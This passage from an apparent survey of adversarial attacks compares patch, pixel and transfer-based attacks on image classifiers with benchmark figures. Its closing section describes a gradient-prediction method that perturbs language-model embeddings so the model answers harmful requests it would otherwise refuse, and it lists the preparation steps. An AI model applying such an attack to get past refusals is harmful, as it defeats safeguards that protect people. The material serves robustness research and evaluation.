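2. In the refine phase, the attacker removes one stroke, redraws the others and tries 25 random replacements. A replacement stays only if it lowers the score further. The attacker works through the strokes in turn.

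An untargeted attack stops as soon as the label is wrong. A targeted attack raises the target label's score and uses strokes only 6 pixels long.

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues ran the untargeted attacks themselves on a ResNet-50, using the same 500 ImageNet images, hardware and query-counting method for each. For the targeted attacks, they took the IMPACT and Patch-RS figures from the IMPACT paper. In all the results below, attacks could make up to 10,000 queries per image and change a nominal 2% of it. The query averages count each failed attack as 10,000 queries.

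| Attack | Untargeted success | Average queries | Seconds per image | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 | 43.0% |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 | 57.8% |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 | 20.0% |

STROKE's main advantage over IMPACT is speed. It used only 5% fewer queries but was about 100 times as fast, because drawing a rectangle takes much less computation than evolving a population of patches. This comparison used a model running on the researchers' own Nvidia H200 graphics card, with many images processed at once. Against a remote service, network delays and rate limits could make the speedup much smaller.

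IMPACT did better than STROKE in targeted attacks on the ResNet-50, at both 1% and 2% coverage. STROKE did much better in targeted attacks on the other two models at 2% coverage, with 80.0% against 35.4% on VGG-16 and 70.8% against 48.2% on ViT-B/16.

The published figures for the other attacks are not fully comparable with STROKE's. When Gupta, Pandya and colleagues reran Patch-RS on ViT-B/16, it succeeded on 94.3% of images with an average of 2,915 queries, whereas the IMPACT paper gives 91.8% and 1,524 queries. Using the rerun figure reduces STROKE's lead in success rate on that model from 3.4 percentage points to 0.9.

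In further tests of STROKE on the ResNet-50, random colours gave 98.4% success and white strokes 95.2%. With slightly shorter strokes, adding the refine phase raised success from 64.0% to 84.6% at nominal 1% coverage and from 95.6% to 99.4% at 2%. The version without the refine phase stopped when the add phase ended, so some of the gain comes from having more queries.

The shape seems to matter less. Circles 6.8 pixels wide succeeded on 96.8% of images with an average of 742 queries, while 6 by 6 squares succeeded on 93.0% with an average of 1,485. The two shapes have almost the same area, so it is hard to see why the squares should need twice as many queries, which is a reason for caution about smaller differences in these tests.

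Adversarial training did not protect against STROKE, which fooled two adversarially trained ResNet-50 models on every image. It needed an average of 243 queries for one and 381 for the other, fewer than for the ordinary ResNet-50. Those models were trained to resist small changes spread over the image, whereas strokes make large changes to a few pixels. PatchGuard, a defence designed against patches, lowered STROKE's success rate to 55.2% on a different network.

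### Why the 2% is nominal

The 2% limit in STROKE applies to the batch's average coverage, not to each image. After each added stroke, the algorithm calculates this average and switches to the refine phase when it reaches the limit. The average includes images that already fool the model and gain no more strokes.

Suppose a batch has 100 images, and the attack fools 80 of them quickly with an average coverage of 0.5%. The other 20 continue to gain strokes until the batch average reaches 2%, and by then they have an average coverage of 8%:

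$$0.8 \times 0.5\% + 0.2 \times 8\% = 2\%$$

The add phase can end sooner only if it reaches the maximum number of strokes. The hardest images, for which a strict limit would matter most, may therefore get a much larger area than the labelled 2%.

The VGG-16 results show how loose the coverage threshold can be. STROKE fooled the model on all 500 images with an average of 176 queries. At 25 queries per stroke, that is an average of at most about eight strokes per image, which cover less than 0.8% of it. If the images ran as one batch, their average coverage never reached 2%, so the threshold never ended the add phase. Most images stayed well below 2%, but a difficult one could exceed it.

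Patch-RS works within a fixed area on each image, so the table does not compare the attacks under the same constraint. STROKE may still be the better untargeted attack. A strict test would stop the attack on each image at 2%, or count any success above that as a failure. The difference in speed is less doubtful because it comes mainly from how little computation it takes to generate each candidate.

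### Segments and single pixels

*Superpixel Attack* changes the whole image and uses regions only to organise the search. It divides the picture into superpixels, which are compact groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Every colour value starts with a change of $\epsilon$ in the same direction. The attacker reverses the change in one colour channel of one superpixel, sends a query and keeps the reversal unless the loss falls. The search starts with up to 4 superpixels and, once all have been tried, moves to finer divisions of up to 16, 64 and then 256. With three colour channels, finishing all four levels takes about 1,020 queries.

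The attack needs scores but no surrogate. Tests covered 19 ImageNet models, most of them robust, with 5,000 images and a perturbation budget of 4/255. After 1,000 queries, its success rate was on average 2.10 percentage points higher than that of the best competing attack on each model. After 100 queries, the average lead was 1.65 points, but on an ordinary ResNet-50 its success rate was 47.5%, compared with 50.1% for SignHunter. These rates include images that the model misclassified before the attack.

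A separate test on a robust ResNet-18 supports the use of superpixels. It varied the shape of the regions but kept the search method the same, and the attacks were most successful when the regions were compact and uniform in colour. Squares are compact, but they often cross the outlines of objects.

*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) searches one pixel at a time. The attacker needs both the victim model's scores and the weights of a surrogate model. The attacker first ranks the pixels by importance using the surrogate's gradient, which takes no queries. At each pixel, the attacker moves the red, green and blue values up or down by $\epsilon$, queries the victim model with all eight combinations, and keeps the best one if it brings the model closer to an error.

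At this precision, one pass over a 224 by 224 image would need 401,408 queries. The following results use a budget of 20,000 queries, which covers only 2,500 pixels, or 5% of the image.

| Victim model | $\epsilon$ | Success rate | Average queries | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 (CIFAR-10) | 4/255 | 100% | 1,997 | 1.8 |
| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 4/255 | 84.7% | 6,662 | 13.2 |
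| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 4/255 | 60.0% | 13,152 | 26.1 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 4/255 | 37.8% | 16,096 | 65.0 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | No limit | 99.9% | 980 | 2.0 |

Raising the query limit to 100,000 increased the success rate on the ResNet-50 at 4/255 from 60.0% to 98.1%. The attack then took an average of 21,816 queries and 44 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, the MCG attack, which trains an image generator beforehand, needed only 745 queries for a success rate of 99.5%.

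The attack's success comes mostly from its queries. When Wang, Chang and colleagues replaced the surrogate's pixel ranking with a random order, the success rate on the ResNet-50 fell only from 60.0% to 54.9%. Ranking the pixels with the victim model's own gradient raised it to 86.1%.

Superpixel Attack reached a misclassification rate of 87.3% on an ordinary ResNet-50 with the same $\epsilon$ and 1,000 queries. Even if the model had misclassified a quarter of those images beforehand, the attack would have caused errors on about 83% of the rest. The two tests used different images, but the gap in results is large enough to suggest that changing whole segments saves many queries. GreedyPixel, however, leaves most of the image unchanged.

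After a full pass, changing a single pixel may still reduce the loss, contrary to what Wang, Chang and colleagues claim, because changing a later pixel can make a different choice better at an earlier one. To rule this out, the attacker would need a complete pass in which no pixel changed. Even then, changing several pixels together might help, so their statement that the result is often close to the best possible rests on experiments.

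### Regions chosen by attention

GreedyPixel uses one surrogate to decide where to begin. *Latent Danger Zone* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called JAD, which uses two surrogates of different types, the convolutional VGG and a vision transformer, to find places where both are sensitive.

Each surrogate produces attention maps, which show how much different parts of the image contribute to its output. Li and colleagues combine the maps from each surrogate's layers, giving later layers more weight, then merge the two surrogates' maps into one. The merged map guides the training of a diffusion model that turns ordinary images into adversarial ones. After training, attacking a new image takes one pass through the diffusion model and often at most one query to check the result.

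Each model's weight in the merged map depends on the average brightness of its own map, which favours a model whose attention is spread out. If a spread-out map averages 0.5 and a focused one averages 0.1, the spread-out map gets five-sixths of the weight, even if the focused map identifies the sensitive place better.

JAD uses attention as soft guidance instead of a mask. It makes its changes in the compressed representation and limits their size there, so a change can affect any pixel of the final image. The method may help an attacker who can submit a complete image, but it does not model one who controls only a sticker or a banner.

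### Visibility

Changing fewer pixels doesn't necessarily make an attack harder to notice. Wang, Chang and colleagues asked 30 people which altered images they could not distinguish from the originals. They compared GreedyPixel with BruSLe, an attack that changes only 50 pixels of an ImageNet photograph but doesn't limit how much each pixel changes. The table shows how many of the 50 ImageNet examples people judged indistinguishable.

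| Attack | Limit per pixel | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack (white-box) | 4/255 | 38 |
| GreedyPixel | 4/255 | 49 |
| GreedyPixel | None | 20 |
| BruSLe | None | 2 |

BruSLe changed about 0.1% of the pixels, but people still noticed the difference in 48 of 50 pictures. AutoAttack can change the whole image, but each change is so faint that people noticed the difference in only 12. Without a limit per pixel, GreedyPixel needed an average of 980 queries on the ResNet-50, which is about 122 pixels at eight queries per pixel. It changed more pixels than BruSLe, but people noticed the changes less often. Wang, Chang and colleagues attribute this to their robust surrogates, which direct the changes towards edges and textures, where noise is harder to see than on a plain background.

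Automatic measures can fail to reflect what people see. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 when the images are identical. On the ResNet-50, it was 0.977 for BruSLe and 0.955 for AutoAttack, so by this measure BruSLe changed the pictures less, the reverse of what people saw. SSIM is averaged over 50,176 pixels, so a few bright dots barely affect it.

The same applies to patches. *IAP* (2025) makes patches harder to notice by considering visibility when choosing both their position and their content. But inconspicuous changes can still be visible. STROKE's lines are visible, and the attack would rely on people taking them for scratches or marks. The user study did not test whether people do.

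### From a digital image to a printed patch

In a digital test, the victim model receives exactly the pixels that the attacker chose, whereas a printed patch has to remain effective despite changes caused by the printer, lighting, camera, distance and angle. *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples* (2024) reports that only a few attacks based on small perturbations work under such conditions, and that these still transfer poorly and fail when the conditions change. Most physical attacks use patches instead.

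NVIDIA researchers used full access to PaliGemma 2, a model that answers questions about images, to alter a picture of a red traffic light so that the model's answer to "should I stop or go?" changed from "stop" to "go". They also optimised a patch on a white square to imitate a sticker, but concluded that such patches were unlikely to work as physical stickers because they would have to be placed exactly to the pixel.

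The usual remedy is Expectation over Transformation, which optimises the patch for an average over many conditions:

$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_T\left[ L\big(f((1 - M_T) \odot x + M_T \odot T(p)),\, y\big) \right]$$

Here $T$ is a random rotation, change of size or change of brightness, and $M_T$ is the mask where the transformed patch lands. Testing each candidate under several random conditions multiplies the queries a black-box attacker needs. With 20 conditions per candidate, STROKE's 796 queries would become about 16,000, even if the search took no more steps.

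Gupta, Pandya and colleagues ran a preliminary physical test of STROKE. They photographed altered images with a Pixel 7 phone, which passed the photographs to a ResNet-50. The phone was always 20 centimetres away and untilted. STROKE's success rate fell from 99% on the digital files to 46% on the photographs. IMPACT, tested in a similar way, fell less, from 85% to 52%. Its larger connected patches may survive blur better than STROKE's two-pixel-wide lines, but the test did not isolate the cause. The reported rates also do not show how many errors the camera would have caused with unaltered images. Because the phone photographed whole altered images under nearly ideal conditions, the test does not establish that strokes on a real object would work.

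Modelling the physical conditions can help considerably. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) attacks face recognition systems that use near-infrared cameras. The attacker puts a patch of infrared-absorbing ink on the face, using differential evolution to choose its shape and position based on the victim model's outputs. A model of how skin reflects infrared light brings the digital trials closer to what the camera will record. In physical tests, the attack's average success rate was 82.46%, compared with 64.18% for the best earlier method. The result applies to a special camera and ink, so it does not carry over to ordinary printed patches.

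Some studies of physical attacks test them only digitally. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) attacks models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The patch is optimised on the vision-language model from which the robot model was developed, without using the robot model's parameters. It is 50 pixels wide and covers 5% of the camera image. Its position varies during optimisation to imitate a sticker, but in the evaluation software inserts it into the camera images. For a robot model that also uses a wrist camera, the software inserts a separate patch into each view at independently chosen positions. A single sticker in a real room could not reproduce this, because its position in one view would constrain its position in the other.

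## Experiments with attacks transferred from other models

A transfer-based attack computes exact gradients on a surrogate model without querying the target. Most methods fool the surrogate on nearly every image, but fooling a different model with the same image is harder. In their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues sort more than a hundred transfer-based attacks into six families and test each family under the same conditions.

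### Why attacks fail on other models

Iterated FGSM fools the surrogate more often than one-step FGSM but transfers less well. In the review's tests, it fooled its ResNet-50 surrogate on 99.6% of images but a vision transformer (ViT) on only 7.5%, compared with 11.9% for the one-step attack. The iterated attack overfits the surrogate by exploiting small irregularities in its loss that other models don't share.

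Liu and Wang (2025), in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, found a sign of this overfitting on the surrogate itself. They kept the image in place and shifted only the perturbation, by up to six pixels in each direction, which gives 169 positions. The perturbation from momentum FGSM, an iterated attack described below, fooled the surrogate in only 24% of these positions, compared with 55% for a stronger transfer method. The five attacks they measured ranked in the same order by this share as by average success on nine models.

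Attacks that look for the smallest possible change may not transfer, because they stop as soon as the image crosses the surrogate's decision boundary, and another model's boundary may lie slightly farther away. If the boundary is 3 levels away on the surrogate and 4 on the victim, a minimal attack stops at 3 and fails, while an attack that uses a full budget of 8 levels in the same direction crosses both. Transfer-based attacks therefore usually use the whole perturbation budget. In *HORNET*, Wu, Cinà and colleagues (2025) ran six minimal attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 model. All six succeeded on every image against that model, but on at most 5.6% of images against four other models. Those four all had defences, so the gap would probably be smaller between undefended models.

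### The common test

Wang and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet-style images of 224 by 224 pixels, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255. They computed the adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 unless a method needed other surrogates. They tested each attack on that ResNet-50, three other convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences.

The published average covers all 13 models, including the surrogate. It is 27.7% for iterated FGSM, 38.3% for momentum FGSM and 67.9% for GRA, a method that averages gradients. Without the surrogate, the averages are 21.7%, 33.1% and 65.4%, so including it raises the average more for weak attacks than for strong ones.

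The averages would also be above zero for an attack that did nothing, because images that a model already misclassifies count as successes. Against the adversarially trained model, iterated FGSM scored 39.7%, and none of the other gradient methods scored above 50%. When the attack had to produce a chosen label, nearly every method succeeded on at most 0.2% of images against that model, so most of the 39.7% probably comes from images the model misclassifies without any attack.

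### Momentum and averaged gradients

The first family changes how the attacker computes each step. Momentum FGSM keeps a running total of past gradients and follows its sign:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})\}$$

The total starts at zero. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values gives every step the same weight, however steep the loss is at that point. The factor $\mu$ sets how quickly old gradients lose weight, and at the usual value of 1 they keep their full weight.

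Suppose the divided gradient at one colour value is 3, then 2, then −1, in millionths. Iterated FGSM raises the value twice and then lowers it. With momentum, the running total is 3, then 5, then 4, so the value rises all three times. A brief reversal, which may be peculiar to the surrogate, therefore doesn't change the direction. Momentum needs no extra gradients and raised the average from 27.7% to 38.3%.

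Most stronger methods in this family also average over the image's surroundings. At each step, the attacker adds $N$ small random changes $\xi_i$ to the current image and computes a gradient for each:

$$\bar g_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x L(f(x_t + \xi_i), y)$$

Averaging gradients over nearby points tends to cancel directions that raise the loss at only one point and keep those that raise it throughout the neighbourhood. Variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) corrects each gradient by its difference from such an average and reached 52.7%. GRA uses the average to correct the current gradient and takes smaller steps where the gradient's sign keeps changing. MEF, the best of the family at 77.5%, searches for the nearby points where the loss is lowest and raises it there, which leads towards a broad plateau of high loss instead of a narrow peak.

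### Transformed images

A second family of attacks transforms the image before computing each gradient. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) groups these methods under data augmentation, the standard practice of training models on altered copies of their images. According to the survey, many of them derive from simple operations such as resizing, shifting and rescaling.

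The first of these attacks, DIM, randomly resizes the image and pads it back to a fixed size. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) tested it on reproductions of the top defences from a 2017 competition. Combined with momentum, it succeeded on 73.0% of images on average, 6.6 percentage points more than the winning attack. In the review, DIM reached 49.6%, compared with 38.3% for momentum alone. It needs only one gradient per step, so it adds almost no computation.

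Later methods transform parts of the image separately. Block shuffle and rotation (BSR) cuts the image into blocks, rearranges and rotates them, and averages the gradients over several such copies. The attack can then rely less on the positions the surrogate has learned for each part of an object. BSR reached 74.0%.

OPS scored 91.2%, much higher than any other method in the review. It combines many transformations with random perturbations of the image and accumulates the gradients. Its success rate was 90.6% on the ViT and 88.9% against DiffPure, a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean the image before classification. The next-best transformation method reached 46.5% against DiffPure. A lead this large should be tested independently, but Liu and Wang did not include OPS in their independent test.

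### New objectives and altered surrogates

The third family replaces the usual loss with one that acts on the surrogate's internal features. FIA computes how much each feature $\phi_k$ in a middle layer contributes to the correct label, averages this over randomly masked copies of the image to get a weight $w_k$, and then minimises

$$\sum_k w_k\, \phi_k(x')$$

The masking is meant to remove features that matter only for one arrangement of pixels. FIA scored 38.6%, no real improvement on momentum, but later methods with better weights did well. The best, BFA, scored 71.6%. It takes its weights from the intermediate images of an iterated attack, suppresses features specific to the surrogate, strengthens those that other models are likely to share, and treats positive and negative contributions separately.

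The fourth family changes the surrogate and keeps the attack the same. BPA does this without any training. A ReLU unit passes no gradient back when its input is negative, so the attacker loses some information about the image. BPA keeps the unit's output but computes the gradient with the derivative of a smoother function, and it treats max-pooling layers similarly. BPA reached 66.5%.

DRA instead fine-tunes the surrogate so that the gradient of its log-probability for a class more closely matches the gradient of the log-density of real images in that class. When the attacker then lowers the probability of the correct label, the image moves towards regions where real images of its class are rare. This should affect any classifier trained on similar images, not just the surrogate.

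DRA averaged 86.4% and was unusually strong against defences. It scored 70.8% on the adversarially trained model, where OPS reached 60.9% and no other untargeted attack in the review exceeded 51%. The attacker needs to do the fine-tuning only once and can then use the result for any number of images.

### Ensembles and trained generators

An attacker with several surrogates can average their outputs and attack them together, so that the irregularities of any one model affect the result less. The review's basic ensemble used momentum FGSM on four convolutional networks. Its average success was 52.2% on the four transformers and five defences, none of which were surrogates, compared with 27.7% for momentum FGSM on the ResNet-50 alone. The ensemble attack required four times as many gradients.

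Training many different networks is expensive, so MBA creates variations of one. It fine-tunes a network once to estimate a probability distribution over its weights, draws sets of weights $w_1, \dots, w_M$ from that distribution, and maximises the average loss:

$$\max_{x'} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L(f_{w_m}(x'), y)$$

MBA had the highest average of the ensemble methods, 74.1%, compared with 66.8% for the basic ensemble. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023) extends MBA beyond varying the weights and reports 75.20% on ten ImageNet models with fine-tuning. That result comes from a different set of victim models, so it does not show whether the extension would have beaten MBA in the review.

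The sixth family trains a second network to produce the perturbations. In LTP, this generator learns to make the surrogate's internal features for the altered image as different as possible from those for the original. A final step clips the result to the budget. Once trained, the generator needs only one forward pass and no gradients for each new image. LTP averaged 75.1%, with 94.1% on the Swin transformer but 53.5% on the ViT.

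The table shows the best untargeted method in each family, with two baselines. The last column averages only the four transformers and five defences.

| Family | Method | ResNet-50 | ViT | All 13 | Transformers and defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Momentum FGSM | 99.9% | 14.5% | 38.3% | 27.7% |
| Baseline | Basic ensemble | 99.4% | 32.2% | 66.8% | 52.2% |
| Gradient | MEF | 99.3% | 68.4% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
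| Input transformation | OPS | 99.8% | 90.6% | 91.2% | 87.7% |
| Objective | BFA | 98.4% | 52.7% | 71.6% | 61.7% |
| Altered surrogate | DRA | 94.3% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| Ensemble | MBA | 99.8% | 53.7% | 74.1% | 63.0% |
| Generator | LTP | 99.6% | 53.5% | 75.1% | 64.4% |

DRA has the lowest success rate on the ResNet-50 and the second-highest on the other models, so success on the original surrogate again does not reliably predict success on other models. Wang and colleagues advise against ranking the families because an attacker can combine them. For example, most of the transformation, objective and surrogate methods in the table already use momentum.

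### Targeted attacks

Targeted attacks transfer much less well, even though the review used 300 steps for them instead of 10. Accidental errors almost never match the target class, so they rarely count as successes. The basic ensemble had an average success rate of 26.2%, but nearly all of its successes were against the four convolutional networks. It succeeded on less than 1% of images against every transformer and defence.

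L2T had the best average, 56.6%. It learns at each step which combination of transformations to apply. M3D reached 46.8% with a generator trained against two classifiers in a way that limits how much it can exploit their differences. SASD-WS, which trains a surrogate with a flatter loss, reached 42.2%. CFM reached 37.7%. It mixes the features of unrelated clean images into those of the adversarial image so that the attack cannot depend on one exact set of features.

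Wang and colleagues' figures contradict two of their conclusions. They name another transformation method, Everywhere Attack, as the best of its group, but it averaged 41.3%, well below L2T, which was designed for untargeted attacks. They also conclude that methods designed for targeted attacks generally do better, but the four specialised transformation methods averaged 20.7% and the five general ones 31.9%.

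Even L2T succeeded on only 0.2% of images against the adversarially trained model and on none against randomised smoothing, a defence that adds noise to the input. OPS, by contrast, reached 45.2% on the adversarially trained model but only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16. Nothing in its design explains why a defended model should be so much easier to attack, so this result needs checking.

### Better transfer for more computation

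Many of the gains come with much more computation. According to *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), variance tuning runs 20 backward passes at each step on randomly altered copies of the image. Over ten steps that is at least 200 passes, compared with 10 for momentum FGSM. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, notes that comparisons with unequal numbers of passes favour the methods that use more.

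Liu and Wang tested whether momentum FGSM would match their own method, LI-Boost, if it used the same number of gradients. LI-Boost shifts the perturbation by random distances while keeping the image in place, and averages the resulting gradients. It uses 30 gradients at each of ten steps, so they ran momentum FGSM for 300 steps. Momentum FGSM's success on Inception-v3 fell from 34.5% to 30.4%, while LI-Boost reached 45.3%. Averaging gradients at each step helped, but adding steps only increased the overfitting.

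They attribute the gain to their objective, but the test shows only that averaging beats taking more steps, not that shifting the perturbation is the best way to average. Variance tuning uses fewer gradients per step, yet in their results it averaged 44.4% over 18 models and defences, compared with 37.9% for LI-Boost with momentum. LI-Boost can also improve attacks that already average gradients. It added 11.2 percentage points to variance tuning and 4.6 to PGN, a gradient method that seeks flat regions, compared with 9.4 for momentum FGSM.

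Liu and Wang timed several attacks on one RTX 4090 graphics card, which gives a more practical comparison. The success rates below are averages over eight undefended models, excluding the ResNet-50 surrogate.

| Attack | Seconds per image | Success | Seconds with LI-Boost | Success with LI-Boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum FGSM | 0.37 | 28.2% | 2.97 | 41.6% |
| BPA | 0.38 | 67.2% | 4.10 | 74.5% |
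| BSR | 0.79 | 81.9% | 15.21 | 90.0% |

BPA takes almost exactly as long as momentum FGSM and succeeds more than twice as often. BSR takes about twice as long as momentum FGSM and succeeds nearly three times as often. Adding LI-Boost to momentum FGSM makes it take eight times as long, and it still succeeds far less often than BPA or BSR. The choice of method matters more here than the amount of computation, although raising BSR's success rate from 81.9% to 90.0% makes it take 19 times as long.

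The extra computation can also substitute for a larger perturbation. At budgets of 8, 10 and 12 levels, LI-Boost with momentum did better than momentum alone did with a budget two levels larger. This is useful because the usual budget of 16/255 may be too generous. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that strong attacks now succeed relatively easily at 16/255 and that recent work has moved to 8/255 and even 4/255.

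Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, argue that an attacker cares about time, not the number of steps. In targeted attacks on a DenseNet-201, SMI-FGSM did slightly better over 100 steps than MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with random resizing. When both ran for 30 minutes per batch, MIDI-FGSM did better because each of its steps takes about half as long. Its success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% with enough steps.

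More steps helped MIDI-FGSM but not Liu and Wang's plain momentum attack. One attack is targeted and the other untargeted, which may explain part of the difference. Random resizing also gives the attacker a new version of the image at every step, so later steps can still add information that isn't specific to one version.

The attacker has no reliable way to tell when to stop. Suya and colleagues found that success on the surrogates reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the victim was still low and rising. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, success peaked after about ten steps, but the loss on the surrogates kept improving until the end.

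### Methods that do not beat the baselines

Wang and colleagues found that several newer methods do worse than established ones. In the gradient family, variance tuning scored 52.7%, and ten of the 21 methods listed after it scored lower, including AI-FGTM (36.3%) and AdaMSI-FGM (39.9%).

Part of this gap reflects computation, since some of the ten use only one or two gradients per step. But AI-FGTM scored two points lower than momentum FGSM, even though both use one gradient per step. Several later transformation methods failed to beat DEM, which extends DIM by averaging over several image sizes and reached 68.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to some papers comparing a new transformation method with gradient methods, which are usually weaker, instead of with earlier transformation methods.

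The same problem affects ensembles. The review concludes that methods which adjust the surrogates' weights or regularise their gradients beat a simple average, but its table barely supports this. The simple average scored 66.8%. AdaEA, which adjusts the weights, scored 67.1%, while SVRE, SMER and CWA scored 66.2%, 65.3% and 59.7%. Some of the methods may not have used the same surrogates. The table lists the same four for every method, but Ghost Networks succeeded on 99.3% of images against the ResNet-50 and only 51.6% against Inception-v3, which looks like the result of using the ResNet-50 as the only surrogate.

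Rankings also depend on the surrogate and on the optimiser a method uses, so a method that fails to beat a baseline in one table may beat it with another surrogate. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, the feature-based method NAA was the best of the gradient-computation methods when combined with iterated FGSM, but the most suitable method varied with the surrogate. A stronger optimiser improved almost all of the gradient-computation methods. In the review, NAA scored only 40.5% with a ResNet-50 surrogate.

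Liu and Wang's results on 5,000 images put four transformation methods in the same order as the review does (DIM, Admix, SIA and BSR, from weakest to strongest). This is reassuring, but the two sets of results are not independent, because Xiaosen Wang co-wrote both papers and both use the same software.

The choice of pretrained weights and the image format can also change the results. Newer versions of the standard pretrained ResNets are more robust, so older weights can make an attack look stronger. Some studies test images stored as decimal numbers, which an attacker could not submit as an ordinary picture file. Wang and colleagues recommend saving each image as a PNG or JPG before testing it.

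### Adding a few queries

An attacker who can send even a few queries can correct some of the failures of pure transfer. Wu and colleagues' method, HORNET, computes an example on a surrogate with a small budget and submits it to the victim. If the example fails, HORNET doubles the budget and tries again. After the first success, it uses binary search to look for a smaller budget that still works. It needs only the victim's label and at most 20 queries per image, and most of the benefit came within the first five to seven queries.

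With PGD as the underlying attack, HORNET succeeded on 93.5% to 100% of images against the four defended CIFAR-10 models that the minimal attacks had almost never fooled. These rates are not comparable with those in the review because HORNET can keep raising the budget. On the two hardest models, some changes exceeded 0.3 of the full range, which would be obvious in a photograph. The size of the change is therefore a better measure of HORNET than its success rate.

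Using several surrogates helped most against those two models, raising success from 69.5% to 99.3% on one and from 53.5% to 98.6% on the other. HORNET's ensemble attacks each surrogate and keeps the smallest change that works on the victim, so part of the gain may come from having more attempts.

Suya and colleagues combined transfer with queries even more simply. They first tried examples computed on four surrogates, then ran Square Attack only on the images where transfer failed. This reduced the average number of queries from 2,317 to 117, and every attack still succeeded. ODS-RGF, a more elaborate method that uses the surrogates to choose its search directions, averaged 1,242 queries and succeeded on 97.7% of images.

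## Experiments on the speed of generating attacks

The time needed to attack one input consists of computation on the attacker's own machine and waiting for the victim model:

$$t = n_f\,t_f + n_b\,t_b + t_o + q\,t_q$$

Here $n_f$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of forward and backward passes the attacker runs through models, and $t_f$ and $t_b$ are the times they take. The attacker sends $q$ queries to the victim and waits $t_q$ for each answer. $t_o$ is the time spent on everything else, such as drawing patches or running an image generator.

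A forward pass computes the model's output, and a backward pass then computes the gradient. The backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass if the software computes only the gradient for the input, and about twice as much if it also computes gradients for the weights, as in training. Each FGSM step needs one forward and one backward pass, while methods that average gradients need several of each per step. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) compares nine attacks and attributes the higher speed of momentum FGSM and two similar methods to the absence of an inner loop that computes these extra gradients.

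In some recent attacks, the surrogate model takes up little of the time. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) gives timings for an attack that generates 3D objects and renders them from several angles. The timed stages total about 12.8 seconds per object, of which the surrogate takes 0.3 seconds, so a faster surrogate would save less than 3% of that time. *ARMOR++* (2026), an attack on deepfake detectors that combines several kinds of perturbation, takes about 75 seconds per image on an RTX 4090 graphics card, excluding seven calls to language and vision-language models.

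### Predicting the gradient

In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) avoid the backward pass by predicting the gradient from a hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next.

One of their examples shows why a hidden state can reveal a gradient. Suppose the state is $(\cos x, \sin x)$. Its derivative is $(-\sin x, \cos x)$, which is the same two numbers swapped, with one sign changed. A fixed linear map can therefore compute the exact derivative from the state at every $x$, without differentiation.

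In a real network the relation is only approximate. Let $H$ be the hidden state and $G$ the gradient with respect to the input. If the two are jointly Gaussian, the average gradient for a given hidden state is

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid H] = \mu_G + \Sigma_{GH}\,\Sigma_{HH}^{-1}(H - \mu_H)$$

where $\mu_G$ and $\mu_H$ are the means, $\Sigma_{HH}$ is the covariance of the hidden state and $\Sigma_{GH}$ is its covariance with the gradient. Suppose both are single numbers, with a mean hidden state of 2, a mean gradient of 0.1, a hidden-state variance of 4 and a covariance of 0.8. The slope is 0.8/4 = 0.2, so a hidden state of 5 gives a predicted gradient of 0.1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.7.

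The formula requires an invertible $\Sigma_{HH}$, and one linear map can work for every input only if the means and covariances are the same for all inputs. Ciosek and colleagues derive the Gaussian property from the theory of infinitely wide networks, and the constant covariances from an idealised input layer built from sines and cosines. Their averages are over random initial weights, not over prompts to one trained model, so the theorem doesn't cover a downloaded model. A weaker result holds for any fixed model and distribution of prompts. The same formula gives the linear map with the smallest mean squared error, though that map may still predict badly.

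They tested the method on language models, which convert each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. The attack changes these numbers to make the model answer a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. It takes some preparation:

1. The attacker runs complete forward and backward passes on a set of training prompts. For each token, the attacker records the hidden state $h_i$ at one middle layer and the gradient $\hat g_i$, scaled to length 1.
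2. The attacker takes several FGSM steps from each prompt and records the same pairs after every step, usually with less weight, so that the predictor also learns from perturbed inputs.
3. The attacker fits a matrix $A$ and a constant $b$ by ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients to ordinary least squares:

$$\min_{A,\,b} \; \sum_i w_i\,\|\hat g_i - A h_i - b\|_2^2 + \lambda \|A\|_2^2$$

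The penalty stabilises the fit when many of the hidden values are correlated. To attack a new prompt, the attacker runs the model only as far as the chosen layer, computes $Ah + b$, and moves each embedding value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the predicted sign. Scaling the gradients to length 1 preserves their signs, which are all that FGSM uses.

### Successful attacks per second

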